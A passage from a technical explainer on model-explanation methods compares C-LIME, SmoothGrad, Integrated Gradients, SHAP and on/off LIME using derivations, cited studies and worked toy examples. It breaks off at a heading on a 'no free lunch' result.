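Another version, C-LIME (continuous LIME), adds Gaussian noise to the original values and fits a linear model directly to the results, without bins or on/off features. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that C-LIME's coefficients equal, on average over the random draws, those of SmoothGrad, which averages the model's slope over many noisy copies of the input.

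This is slightly surprising, since C-LIME never calculates a slope, but the reason is fairly simple. Let *εᵢ* be the noise added to feature *i*, with standard deviation *σ* and independent of the noise in the other features. Least squares then gives feature *i* the coefficient

Cov(*f*(*x* + *ε*), *εᵢ*) / *σ*²

The Gaussian density *p* satisfies *ε* *p*(*ε*) = −*σ*² *p′*(*ε*). If we write the covariance as an integral, substitute this and integrate by parts, the derivative moves from *p* to *f*, and the covariance becomes *σ*² times the average slope of *f*, a result known as Stein's lemma. Dividing by the variance, which is also *σ*², leaves the average slope.

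As the noise shrinks, the noisy copies get closer to the input, and the average slope approaches the slope at the input, which is the gradient. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) use the same limit in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* to connect SmoothGrad with the plain gradient.

When a model is nonlinear, the amount of noise can change which feature ranks higher. For example, if *f* = *x*₁³ + 4*x*₂, the slope for *x*₂ is 4 everywhere. The slope for *x*₁ is 3*x*₁², which averages 3 + 3*σ*² under noise with variance *σ*² centered at *x*₁ = 1, so *x*₁ ranks higher only when *σ*² is greater than 1/3.

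| Noise *σ* | First feature | Second feature | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 3 | 4 | Second |
| 0.5 | 3.75 | 4 | Second |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | First |

The ranking changes at *σ* = 0.58. Sampling error plays no part in this, because the figures are exact averages.

The equivalence with slopes holds only for models with useful slopes. A decision tree's output is flat except where it jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and SmoothGrad averages only zeros. A linear fit can still give a nonzero coefficient if the noise is wide enough to cross a jump.

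C-LIME's coefficients are slopes, like the weights in the investment example. Coefficients for on/off features and bins compare a feature's actual value with something else, so they are closer to contributions. "LIME" scores from two analyses may therefore measure different things. Han and colleagues argue that fitting a surrogate with on/off inputs to a model with continuous inputs isn't true function approximation, because the two functions don't take the same inputs.

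### Choosing the neighbourhood

We can't rely on the quality of the fit to choose the width. For a smooth model with Gaussian noise, a smaller neighbourhood generally gives a better linear fit, because any smooth curve looks straight from close enough. If we kept choosing the better fit, we would end up with the gradient, which describes the effect of a tiny change, but our applicant may want to know about an extra $5,000 of income.

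When features are binned, a very narrow kernel fails differently, because almost all the weight goes to rows that share every bin with the input. With almost no weight on other rows to compare them with, every coefficient in the surrogate shrinks towards zero. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend wide kernels for this reason and consider the default width satisfactory. Wide kernels avoid the vanishing coefficients but give up much of the locality that LIME is named after.

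Han and colleagues prove a general version of the problem, which they call a "no free lunch" theorem. For any surrogate that fits well in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least *d*, the smallest worst-case error that any surrogate of the same kind could achieve over all possible inputs. If the model is itself linear, *d* is zero and the bound is trivial. Otherwise, a good fit in one neighbourhood doesn't guarantee a good fit in another.

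The proof works by choosing an input where the surrogate fits badly and building a neighbourhood that includes it, but that input may be far from the cases the user cares about. So the theorem shows that an explanation can be called the best only for a specified neighbourhood, not that a particular LIME explanation is misleading. Sarpong and Commey accordingly list the distribution of altered inputs among the assumptions that a study should report.

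Even in the chosen neighbourhood, the reported fit may be too high. Han and colleagues note that, to their knowledge, LIME implementations don't hold back any of the altered inputs to test the surrogate, as is normal when training a model. The surrogate can therefore overfit when the sample is small.

### Different results from the same settings

Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that LIME is fairly robust to sampling noise because it gives little weight to samples far from the input. Later researchers have mostly disagreed. *Green LIME* (2025) identifies instability between runs as the most common criticism of the method.

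*S-LIME* (2021) used LIME to explain the same prediction of a 500-tree random forest several times and got different explanations. The lasso adds to this instability by raising the chance of selecting a spurious feature. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) points to another source of randomness in LIME's software for tabular data, which draws a new value from inside each bin, so two altered rows with the same ones and zeros can get different outputs from the model.

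There are several ways to measure the variation. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) records how often each feature ranks among the top few over repeated runs, and separates this from the effect of changing LIME's settings. *BayLIME* (2020) uses Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 (no agreement between runs) to 1 (complete agreement). *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) allows for some noise by counting explanations as stable if repeated runs are statistically equal.

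For a rough estimate of the noise, suppose the surrogate typically misses the model's output by 0.15 and all rows are weighted equally. With four bins and *n* altered rows, the standard error of a coefficient is then about 0.35/√*n*, or 0.005 at the default of 5,000 rows. If two features have true coefficients of 0.20 and 0.10, their order will almost never change between runs. If the coefficients are 0.052 and 0.050, a single run will order them correctly only slightly more often than chance. Separating them reliably (by two standard errors of the difference) would take about 240,000 rows.

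Larger samples are the obvious remedy, but each added row requires another run of the model. Ribeiro and colleagues needed just under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction of a 1,000-tree forest with 5,000 samples. At the same speed, 240,000 samples would take over two minutes. Explaining one prediction of their image network already took around ten minutes. *Green LIME* notes that remedies based on repeated runs also require a lot of computation, and that some applications need an explanation immediately.

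It is hard to know in advance how many samples LIME needs to explain a prediction. To avoid wasting them, *S-LIME* tests during the run whether the selection of features is stable and draws more samples only if it isn't.

Fixing the random seed makes LIME return the same explanation every time, but a different seed could still give a different ranking. Another approach removes the randomness by using real training cases near the input instead of random ones. This makes the explanation stable, but *OptiLIME* (2020) warns that it may approximate the model badly in regions with few training cases.

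None of these remedies determines which neighbourhood to use. More samples bring the coefficients closer to the values determined by the bins and kernel width, but different bins or widths can still give different values. In the "not bad" example, we used every possible version of the review, and the sign of the coefficient for "bad" still depended on *σ*.

Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tested LIME and several other methods on four tabular datasets. They found that explanations strongly tended to be less stable when the prediction was uncertain because the model had too little data. They propose spending more computation on these explanations, or skipping them when the computing budget is tight. However, they measured stability by changing the input slightly and comparing the feature rankings. A LIME explanation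 could pass this test and still vary between runs on an unchanged input if two features have nearly equal coefficients.

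## Integrated Gradients: adding up slopes along a path

Like SHAP, Integrated Gradients divides the gap between a prediction and a baseline output among the features. It does this using the model's slopes, which KernelSHAP and LIME never calculate, so it needs a model with useful slopes and software that can compute them.

### Saturation

A model's *gradient* at an input is a list of slopes, one per feature. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when that feature rises slightly and the others stay fixed. In a linear model, the slopes are the weights. People often explain linear models by multiplying each weight by its feature's value, so it seems natural to explain any model by doing the same with its slopes at the input.

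This fails when the output levels off, a problem called *saturation*. Suppose a lender's score rises with income up to $50,000 and is flat above that. An applicant who earns $100,000 may get much of her score from her income, but the slope at $100,000 is zero, so income gets no credit.

An image network's output often levels off before the image is fully visible. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) recorded a network's output while an image faded in from a baseline image. The score for the correct object rose early and then barely changed, so the slopes at the finished image gave little information about how the network had reached its answer.

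### Distance times average slope

Integrated Gradients looks at the slopes along the whole straight line from the baseline *x′* to the input *x*. The score of feature *i* is

(*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ [∂*F*/∂*xᵢ* at *x′* + *α*(*x* − *x′*)] d*α*

where *F* is the model and *α* runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the feature's average slope along the line, and the factor in front is the distance the feature travels. For the applicant who earns $100,000, with a baseline income of zero, the slope is positive over the first half of the line and zero over the second. If income is the only feature that affects the score, it gets credit for the entire rise.

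In each tiny step along the line, each feature changes the output by about its slope times its movement. Summing over the features gives the change in output for that step, and summing over all the steps gives *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x′*). Integrated Gradients adds up the same terms but keeps a separate total for each feature, which is why the scores are complete.

Software approximates the integral with the average slope at *m* evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the right answer, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. Fan and colleagues used 50 for their clinical models. The number of points needed does not depend directly on the number of features, whereas adding the pixels of a 100 × 100 image one at a time takes 10,000 runs of the model for just one ordering.

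Completeness helps check whether *m*, the number of steps, is large enough. For *F* = *x*₁²*x*₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the scores should add up to 1. Taking the slope at the end of each step gives a total of 1.155 with 10 steps and 1.030 with 50. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend increasing *m* if the total is too far off. But a correct total doesn't guarantee correct scores, because errors can cancel. For *F* = *x*₁³ − *x*₂³ with the same baseline and input, the scores should be 1 and −1. A single step gives 3 and −3, which also add up to 0.

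The method has helped researchers find real faults in models. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicted the activity of molecules, several atoms in the same molecule received identical scores even though they were bonded to different atoms. This led them to discover that the network's design did not fully combine information about atoms with information about their bonds.

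### Corners, jumps and decision trees

The argument for completeness requires the slopes to account for every change in the output. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed that this holds if the output is continuous and has slopes almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that these conditions aren't enough, because Cantor's staircase is a continuous curve that climbs from 0 to 1 even though its slope is zero almost everywhere. They prove completeness under stricter conditions, which limit how steeply the output can change and require slopes to exist at almost every point of the path itself.

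Common neural networks satisfy the limit on steepness, but the path can still run along a corner of the function. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the example max(*x*₁, *x*₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The two features are equal everywhere on the path, and the function has a corner wherever they are equal, so the scores are undefined.

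Software will usually return an answer anyway. A network can compute the maximum as ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + *x*₂, where ReLU(*z*) is *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. Software usually treats ReLU's slope at zero as 0, which gives the second feature all the credit. Swapping the features in the formula gives all the credit to the first. Exact ties should be rare for continuous features, but they arise easily when two on/off features both go from 0 to 1.

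Decision trees are a more serious problem because their output changes only in jumps. The slope between jumps is zero, so Integrated Gradients, like SmoothGrad, averages only zeros and gives every feature a score of zero, even when the prediction is far from the baseline output. The same is true for a sum of many trees. One could credit each jump to the feature whose threshold the line crosses, but the formula doesn't do this. SHAP and LIME don't have this problem because they compare outputs. Comparing all three methods on one model therefore requires a neural network or another model with useful slopes.

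### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues first looked for an experiment that would show which attributions were good. They found that none of the tests they could think of distinguished a bad method from a badly behaved model or from the effects of unnatural test inputs. They therefore argued from axioms:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and have different outputs, that feature's score is not zero. A second part is Shapley's dummy property, which gives zero to a feature the model ignores.
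- Implementation invariance: two networks with the same output for every possible input get the same attributions, however they calculate it.
- Completeness: the scores add up to the prediction minus the baseline output.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores. This extends Shapley's additivity.
- Symmetry: suppose swapping two features never changes the output. If they also have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

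The plain gradient fails sensitivity because of saturation, and DeepLIFT fails implementation invariance. LIME satisfies implementation invariance, but Sundararajan and colleagues note that it can fail sensitivity if its whole neighbourhood lies in a flat part of the model.

### How unique is the straight line?

Integrated Gradients adds up slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the input, but other paths can give different scores. Lerma and Lucas illustrate this with *F* = *x*₁*x*₂, the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). If we draw the path inside the unit square, the first feature's score is the area under the path and the second feature's score is the area above it. The straight line gives each feature ½, while a path that runs along the bottom of the square and then up the right side gives the first feature 0 and the second 1. Both attributions are complete because their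 scores add up to 1, the change in *F* between the baseline and the input.

Sundararajan and colleagues justified the straight line by claiming that path methods are the only ones that satisfy implementation invariance, linearity, completeness and the dummy property, and that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. Later authors found errors in both claims.

The claim about path methods relied on a theorem by Eric Friedman about dividing the cost of a project among its participants. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions*, point out that this cost never falls when a participant demands more, and that nobody pays a negative share. A model's output can fall when a feature increases, so the theorem doesn't carry over. On Friedman's paths, each feature moves only from its baseline value towards its actual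 value. Without the restrictions on costs, paths on which features turn back also satisfy the axioms.

For *F* = *x*₁*x*₂, a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) could go once around the unit square before finishing. It raises the first feature to 1, then the second, lowers the first to 0, then the second, and finally raises the first and then the second again. Along this path, the first feature gets −1 and the second gets 2. These scores add up to 1, as completeness requires, but the first feature's negative score is strange because raising that feature never lowers the output.

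Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim with an axiom called *non-decreasing positivity*, which forbids negative scores if the output never falls as features move from the baseline towards the input. The methods that still qualify all use paths that never turn back, or averages over such paths. Sundararajan and Najmi's uniqueness proof for Integrated Gradients had the same gap, which the axiom also closes.

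The claim about symmetry fails for a simpler reason. Lerma and Lucas note that the axiom only applies when two features have the same baseline value and the same actual value, so in all other cases the path does not have to be straight. They construct a method that takes advantage of this, but they call it artificial and see no reason to stop using the straight path.

More importantly, Baseline Shapley (the version with one fixed baseline) also satisfies every axiom on the list, as the original paper already noted. We therefore cannot use the axioms to choose between Integrated Gradients and SHAP, even after the repairs.

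Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that Integrated Gradients is unique under several stronger sets of axioms. The first set covers only methods that use a single path without turning back. It requires symmetry, and scores must stay the same when a feature's units change, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Another requires that if one feature's slope is everywhere at least as large as another's, its score per unit of distance is at least as large too. A third includes *proportionality*, which requires each feature's score to be proportional to its value when the output depends only on the features' sum and the baseline is zero.

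Dividing credit proportionally can change how features rank. Suppose a lender offers an applicant the amount by which her total income exceeds $30,000. She earns $30,000 in salary and $10,000 in rental income, so the offer is $10,000. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients credits $7,500 to her salary and $2,500 to her rental income, in proportion to the amounts. The Shapley value credits $5,000 to each, because neither source alone would have earned her an offer.

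I find both answers reasonable. One counts a dollar of rent as much as a dollar of salary, and the other reflects that she needed both sources. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality seems more natural for sharing costs than for explaining models, and they doubt that a single best attribution method exists.

### Shapley values for divisible players

Integrated Gradients also extends Shapley's idea. In 1974, Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published a theory of games with so many participants that each one is negligible, as in a large economy. Economists used their solution, the *Aumann-Shapley value*, to divide costs among people who can each demand any amount of a service. Integrated Gradients applies the same solution to a model's features.

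We can cut each feature's move from baseline to input into a thousand equal parts and add the parts of all the features in random order. When half of all the parts have been added, about half of each feature's parts have been too, so the model's input is roughly halfway along the straight line from baseline to input. Each new part changes the model's output by about the part's size times the slope for that feature at that point. As the parts get smaller, each feature's total approaches its Integrated Gradients score, whereas SHAP adds each feature whole.

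The earlier loan offer was the smaller of two ceilings. The two methods divided it differently because Integrated Gradients raises both ceilings together, while the Shapley value raises them one at a time.

With a baseline of zero, the Shapley value splits a product of powers equally among its features, while Integrated Gradients splits it in proportion to their exponents. For *x*₁¹⁰⁰*x*₂, Integrated Gradients gives 100/101 of the output to the first feature and 1/101 to the second. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the equal split naive. But if both features can only be 0 or 1, *x*₁¹⁰⁰ equals *x*₁ for every possible input, and the two features play identical roles. Integrated Gradients still favours the first because it uses the model's slopes at values like 0.5, which no real case has.

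As *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) also shows, Integrated Gradients divides a product among its features in proportion to their exponents. It therefore splits a product of two different features, each to the first power, in half, as the Shapley value does. So, given the same single baseline, the two methods agree exactly for any model made up of linear terms, squares and products of two features. They can differ only when the model has more complicated interactions, including corners such as the one in the loan offer.

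### Choosing the baseline

The formula multiplies each average slope by the feature's distance from the baseline, so a feature that equals its baseline value always scores zero. In an example from Sturmfels and colleagues, a network correctly recognised a killer whale, but Integrated Gradients did not highlight the black parts of the animal because the baseline was black. A baseline of any other single colour likewise gives zero to pixels of that colour.

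The same thing happens with tables of numbers. Sturmfels and colleagues imagine a patient with a blood sugar level of zero, which would be fatal. With a baseline of zero, blood sugar gets no credit for the model's prediction that the patient is at high risk. Our rejected loan applicant has no missed payments, so if the baseline has none either, her clean record scores zero however much it affects the model's prediction. A baseline is supposed to give no credit to absent features, but here it treats a fact about her payment history as if it were missing information.

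Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with a score near zero, but warn that this is not enough. One could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope until the network's score for "elephant" is zero. With that picture as the baseline, the attributions for an elephant photograph would partly reflect the microscope. So they also want the baseline to contain no signal. For text, they replace each word's numerical representation with zeros. This doesn't correspond to any valid text, but they argue that it works because training tends to shrink the representations of unimportant words towards zero.

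Sturmfels and colleagues describe four other baselines for images, each with a drawback:

| Baseline | How to make it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum distance | Give each pixel the allowed value farthest from its actual one | Contains a lot of information about the original image |
| Blurred | Blur the original image | Favours pixels that differ from their neighbours |
| Uniform noise | Draw each pixel at random from all allowed values | Some pixels match the original by chance |
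| Gaussian noise | Add random noise to the original image | Some pixels match the original by chance |

Averaging over many random baselines removes the chance matches, but averaging over a few fixed ones may only change which pixels the method ignores. Lundstrom and colleagues mention a tutorial for the machine-learning software TensorFlow that averages results from a black and a white baseline. For a linear model, this is the same as using a single mid-grey baseline, so the method gives no credit to mid-grey pixels instead of black or white ones.

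*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) introduced *expected gradients*, which draws its baselines from the training data. For each sample, the method picks a random training case and a random point on the line from that case to the input. It then multiplies each feature's slope at that point by the difference between the feature's values in the input and the training case. The feature's score is the average of these products over many samples. Apart from sampling error, the scores add up to the prediction minus the model's average output over the baselines. Because the sampling is random, repeated runs can give different scores, which doesn't happen with a fixed baseline.

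Expected gradients makes the same comparison as marginal SHAP when both use the same background data. The remaining difference is that SHAP switches features one at a time, while expected gradients moves them all together. The two agree for a linear model, where a feature whose value is exactly average still scores zero. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) argues that expected gradients often overstates the importance of irrelevant background in images.

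### Choosing the path

Even with a fixed baseline, some researchers have replaced the straight line because its attributions for images can be noisy. A deep network's slopes fluctuate sharply along the line, and the method includes these fluctuations in its sum. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) proposes a path that adapts to the model. The straight line changes every pixel at the same relative rate, but the guided path changes the pixels with the smallest slopes first and leaves the ones that matter most until later. For a photograph of a flower pot, the guided path produces less noise outside the pot.

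A tidier picture is an improvement only if the network ignores the object's surroundings. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, where Integrated Gradients also highlighted the leaf. They point out that an object's context may contribute to the prediction, so a tidier picture could leave out something the network used.

With a guided path, linearity is also no longer guaranteed, because the path depends on the model, and two models and their sum may each follow a different one. The scores are still complete, and *Guided Integrated Gradients* includes a proof that the method preserves symmetry.

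Lundstrom and colleagues describe another alternative, which starts from a blurred version of the image and gradually removes the blur. This avoids having to pick a baseline colour, but the scores then measure how the prediction changes as detail comes into focus, rather than as the image brightens from a black baseline.

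## One prediction ranked three ways, and why

Suppose a model with three features has the formula

*f* = *x*₁*x*₂² + 0.2*x*₁ + 0.4*x*₃⁶

The input is (1, 1, 1), where the output is 1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.6. The baseline is (0, 0, 0), where the output is 0. Each of the three methods puts a different feature first:

| Method | First feature | Second feature | Third feature | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
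| SHAP | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 | First |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.40 | Second |
| LIME with very small Gaussian noise | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 | Third |

The SHAP row uses Baseline Shapley, which fills in absent features from the single baseline. The LIME row uses C-LIME, the version that adds Gaussian noise to the feature values. All nine scores are exact up to rounding, so sampling noise doesn't cause the disagreement.

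### Working out the scores

SHAP switches features from their baseline values to their actual values. With three features there are eight combinations, and the model's output for each is:

| Features switched on | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| First | 0.2 |
| Second | 0 |
| Third | 0.4 |
| First and second | 1.2 |
| First and third | 0.6 |
| Second and third | 0.4 |
| All three | 1.6 |

The third feature always adds 0.4, whatever else is on. The first adds 0.2 if the second is off and 1.2 if the second is already on. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so the first feature's score is 0.70. The second adds nothing if the first is off and 1 if the first is already on, so its score is 0.50.

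Integrated Gradients moves all three features together, so at a fraction *α* of the way from the baseline each one equals *α*. The slopes there, and their averages as *α* runs from 0 to 1, are:

- first feature: *x*₂² + 0.2 = *α*² + 0.2, which averages ⅓ + 0.2 = 0.53
- second feature: 2*x*₁*x*₂ = 2*α*², which averages ⅔ = 0.67
- third feature: 2.4*x*₃⁵ = 2.4*α*⁵, which averages 0.40

Every feature travels a distance of 1, so these averages are already the scores.

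With very small Gaussian noise, LIME's coefficients are the slopes at the input itself. Setting *α* to 1 in the same three formulas gives 1.2, 2.0 and 2.4. They add up to 5.6, not 1.6, because slopes at a single point don't have to satisfy completeness.

The scores measure different things. SHAP's 0.70 is the average amount the first feature adds to the output when the features are switched on one at a time in random order. The 0.67 from Integrated Gradients is the part of the output's rise that comes from the second feature when all three features grow at the same pace. LIME's 2.4 is the rate at which the output would change if the third feature changed slightly.

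Raising the third feature by 0.01 adds about 0.025 to the prediction, compared with 0.020 for the second and 0.012 for the first. The order reverses when one feature is set to zero instead. Removing the first lowers the prediction by 1.2, the second by 1.0 and the third by only 0.4. The sixth power is steep near 1 and almost flat at lower values, so most of the third feature's range contributes very little.

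### Changing one choice at a time

SHAP and Integrated Gradients use the same baseline here and disagree about only one of the model's three terms, *x*₁*x*₂², which equals 1 at the input. SHAP gives each feature half of that value, while Integrated Gradients gives ⅓ to *x*₁ and ⅔ to *x*₂. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) derive the two methods' scores for a term of this kind at any input and baseline in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*.

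The exponent on *x*₂ doesn't affect SHAP here, because each feature is only ever 0 or 1. If we replace *x*₂² with *x*₂, all eight outputs in the table stay the same, and so do the SHAP scores. The slopes along the line do change, and Integrated Gradients now gives the same scores as SHAP, (0.70, 0.50, 0.40). If we also replace *x*₃⁶ with *x*₃, the slopes at the input become (1.2, 1.0, 0.4) and all three methods rank the features in the same order, so the original different rankings came entirely from the two exponents.

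More generally, Feng and colleagues show that SHAP and Integrated Gradients agree for any sum of smooth one-feature functions, and for any product in which each feature appears once. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) also derives conditions under which the two methods agree, using each of Shapley's axioms once.

Models fitted to data rarely have such a simple form. Feng and colleagues simulated 10,000 cases from a sum of one-feature functions, where the two methods should agree exactly, and trained a neural network on them. The methods' scores differed slightly because the network only approximated the original function. In a second simulation, with interactions between features, the differences for the network were not much larger than for the true function. The team concluded that users can choose whichever method is more convenient. However, they compared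 the sizes of the scores, not the rankings. In our example, the two methods' scores differ by at most 0.17, which is enough to change which feature ranks first.

Integrated Gradients and small-noise LIME both give slopes here, because every distance from the baseline is 1 and multiplying by it changes nothing. But LIME takes the slopes at the input, while Integrated Gradients averages them over the whole line. We can move gradually between the two by averaging over only the last part of the line, from *α* = *a* to *α* = 1. At *a* = 0 this gives the Integrated Gradients scores, and as *a* approaches 1 it approaches LIME's. The second feature ranks first until *a* reaches 0.87, so the third feature ranks first only when we average over roughly the last eighth of the line or less.

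### LIME with on/off features

LIME's original version switches features on and off instead of adding noise to their values. Suppose it flips a fair coin for each feature to choose between its actual value and its baseline, and the kernel multiplies an altered input's weight by *q*, between 0 and 1, for each feature that is off. An exponential kernel of width *σ* does this with *q* = exp(−1/*σ*²) if the squared distance is the number of features that are off.

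For each feature, "on" then carries a weight of 1 and "off" a weight of *q*, so the feature is on in a share

*p* = 1/(1 + *q*)

of the weighted sample, independently of the others. Because of this independence, a feature's regression coefficient is just the weighted average output with the feature on minus the weighted average with it off. The first feature adds 0.2, plus another 1 whenever the second is on, so its coefficient is 0.2 + *p*. The second adds 1 whenever the first is on, which gives *p*. The third always adds 0.4.

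| Kernel | *p* | Coefficients | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (*q* = 1) | 0.50 | (0.70, 0.50, 0.40) | 1.60 |
| *q* = 0.5 | 0.67 | (0.87, 0.67, 0.40) | 1.93 |
| Very narrow (*q* close to 0) | Close to 1 | (1.20, 1.00, 0.40) | 2.60 |

Since *p* is never below 0.5, the order is always first, second, third. This is the same as SHAP's order and the reverse of the order LIME gave with small Gaussian noise. Whether LIME and SHAP disagree about this prediction therefore depends on a choice made inside LIME.

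The flat kernel even reproduces the SHAP scores in this example, but it doesn't in general. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) studies this kind of fit for cooperative games. At *p* = ½ the coefficients are *Banzhaf values*, which average a player's added value over all coalitions with equal weight, rather than over all orders of joining as the Shapley value does. Averaging the coefficients over *p* from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value.

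Once each feature is reduced to on or off, the features in our model interact only in pairs, so the coefficients change linearly with *p* and their average over all *p* equals their value at the midpoint. The two differ for a product of three features, where each coefficient is *p*², which is ¼ at the midpoint but averages ⅓. If the model were *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ + 0.3*x*₄, with the same inputs of 1 and baselines of 0, LIME with a flat kernel would rank the fourth feature first (0.30 against 0.25), and SHAP would rank it last (0.30 against 0.33).

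*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) also found that the kernel significantly affects how a method divides nonlinear effects among features. Equal weights give Banzhaf values, which are an alternative measure of importance and not just a poor approximation to Shapley values. Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024) developed a regression like KernelSHAP's to estimate them in *Kernel Banzhaf*.

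Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, put these methods in a common form. Each computes its scores as weighted sums of the same list of outputs, one for every subset of features. The four times that the first feature can switch on in our model show how the weights differ:

| Already on | First feature adds | Shapley weight | Banzhaf weight | Occlusion weight |
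|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | ⅓ | ¼ | 0 |
| Second | 1.2 | ⅙ | ¼ | 0 |
| Third | 0.2 | ⅙ | ¼ | 0 |
| Second and third | 1.2 | ⅓ | ¼ | 1 |
| Score | | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.20 |

*Occlusion* removes one feature at a time from the complete input and records the drop in output. On/off LIME's scores approach occlusion's as the kernel gets very narrow.

### Agreement from a shared baseline

Changing the baseline slightly can also remove the conflict between SHAP and Integrated Gradients. If the second feature's baseline is 0.2 instead of 0, the baseline output is still 0. SHAP gives (0.72, 0.48, 0.40) and Integrated Gradients gives (0.61, 0.59, 0.40), so the rankings match.

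With the baseline (0, 1, 0), SHAP and Integrated Gradients agree. The second feature now stays at 1, so it scores 0. The first adds 1.2 and the third adds 0.4 regardless of the order in which they change, and their gradients are constant along the line. On/off LIME gives the same scores, (1.2, 0, 0.4), for every *q*.

Three methods now return identical scores, but their agreement isn't evidence that the second feature is unimportant. The model still has a slope of 2 for that feature at the input, and setting it to 0 would cut the output from 1.6 to 0.6. Methods may agree only because they share a baseline.

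### Eight methods as one kind of fit

Han and colleagues describe these choices within one framework, which they call *local function approximation*. They show that eight attribution methods all look for the simple model *g** that solves

*g** = the *g* in *G* that minimises E[*ℓ*(*f*, *g*, *x*₀, *ξ*)]

Here *x*₀ is the input and *ξ* is random noise that alters it. The distribution of *ξ* and the rule for combining it with *x*₀ define the neighbourhood. The method chooses *g* from *G*, a set of simple models that are linear in all eight cases. The loss *ℓ* measures how badly *g* approximates *f* on an altered input, and E is the average over the noise. A loss is valid only if its average is zero exactly when *f* and *g* match throughout the neighbourhood.

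The eight methods use two losses. *Squared error* compares the outputs of *f* and *g*, and *gradient matching* compares their slopes. Gradient matching determines the weights of *g* but not its constant, since adding a constant doesn't change any slope. The last column of the table below shows each method's result for our example.

| Method | Altered inputs | Loss | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Add Gaussian noise (here *σ* = 0.5) | Squared error | (1.45, 2.00, 10.65) |
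| SmoothGrad | Add Gaussian noise (here *σ* = 0.5) | Gradient matching | (1.45, 2.00, 10.65) |
| Plain gradient | Add Gaussian noise, *σ* → 0 | Gradient matching | (1.20, 2.00, 2.40) |
| Integrated Gradients | Multiply the input by a random number from 0 to 1 | Gradient matching | (0.53, 0.67, 0.40) |
| Gradient × Input | Multiply the input by a random number from *a* to 1, *a* → 1 | Gradient matching | (1.20, 2.00, 2.40) |
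| LIME | Switch features off, exponential kernel | Squared error | (0.2 + *p*, *p*, 0.40) |
| KernelSHAP | Switch features off, Shapley kernel | Squared error | (0.70, 0.50, 0.40) |
| Occlusion | Switch off one feature at a time | Squared error, fitted to the drop in output | (1.20, 1.00, 0.40) |

Integrated Gradients can be derived as a regression in a few steps. Multiplying the input by a random number between 0 and 1 picks a random point on the line from zero to the input. The surrogate *w*·*ξ* has a constant slope *wᵢ* for feature *i*. By the chain rule, the model's corresponding slope is *xᵢ* times ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ* at that point, which varies along the line. The constant closest to a varying quantity, in squared distance, is its average. The best *wᵢ* is therefore *xᵢ* times the average of ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ* along the line, which is the Integrated Gradients score with a baseline of zero.

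The loss can matter even when the neighbourhood stays the same. For the term 0.4*x*₃⁶ alone, with *x*₃ spread evenly between 0 and 1, gradient matching gives a weight of 0.40, but an ordinary least-squares line has a slope of 0.26. With Gaussian noise the two losses lead to the same weights, which is why C-LIME and SmoothGrad have the same scores in the table.

To test the framework, Han and colleagues trained neural networks to predict life expectancy from data on countries' health and economies. They explained predictions for 100 test cases with standard attribution software and again by solving the fitting problem directly. The two versions of each method gave very similar scores. DeepLIFT doesn't fit the framework because it fails implementation invariance, so it can't be approximating the function the network computes.

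*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses the framework to explain why methods disagree. It also extends the comparison to attribution methods for training data. One of these, Datamodels, fits a linear surrogate with an on/off input for each training case, much as LIME does for each word. Two of the 2025 paper's authors also wrote the original paper, so it develops the idea more than it independently tests it.

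Some of these fits approximate the model poorly. Halfway along the line from the baseline to our input, the model's output is 0.23, but the surrogate for Integrated Gradients gives half of 1.6, or 0.8. It matches the model only at the two ends. When only the first feature is on, KernelSHAP's surrogate gives 0.7, while the model gives 0.2. Each surrogate is the best linear fit under its own loss and neighbourhood, but even the best linear fit to a strongly curved model can be poor.

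### No free lunch

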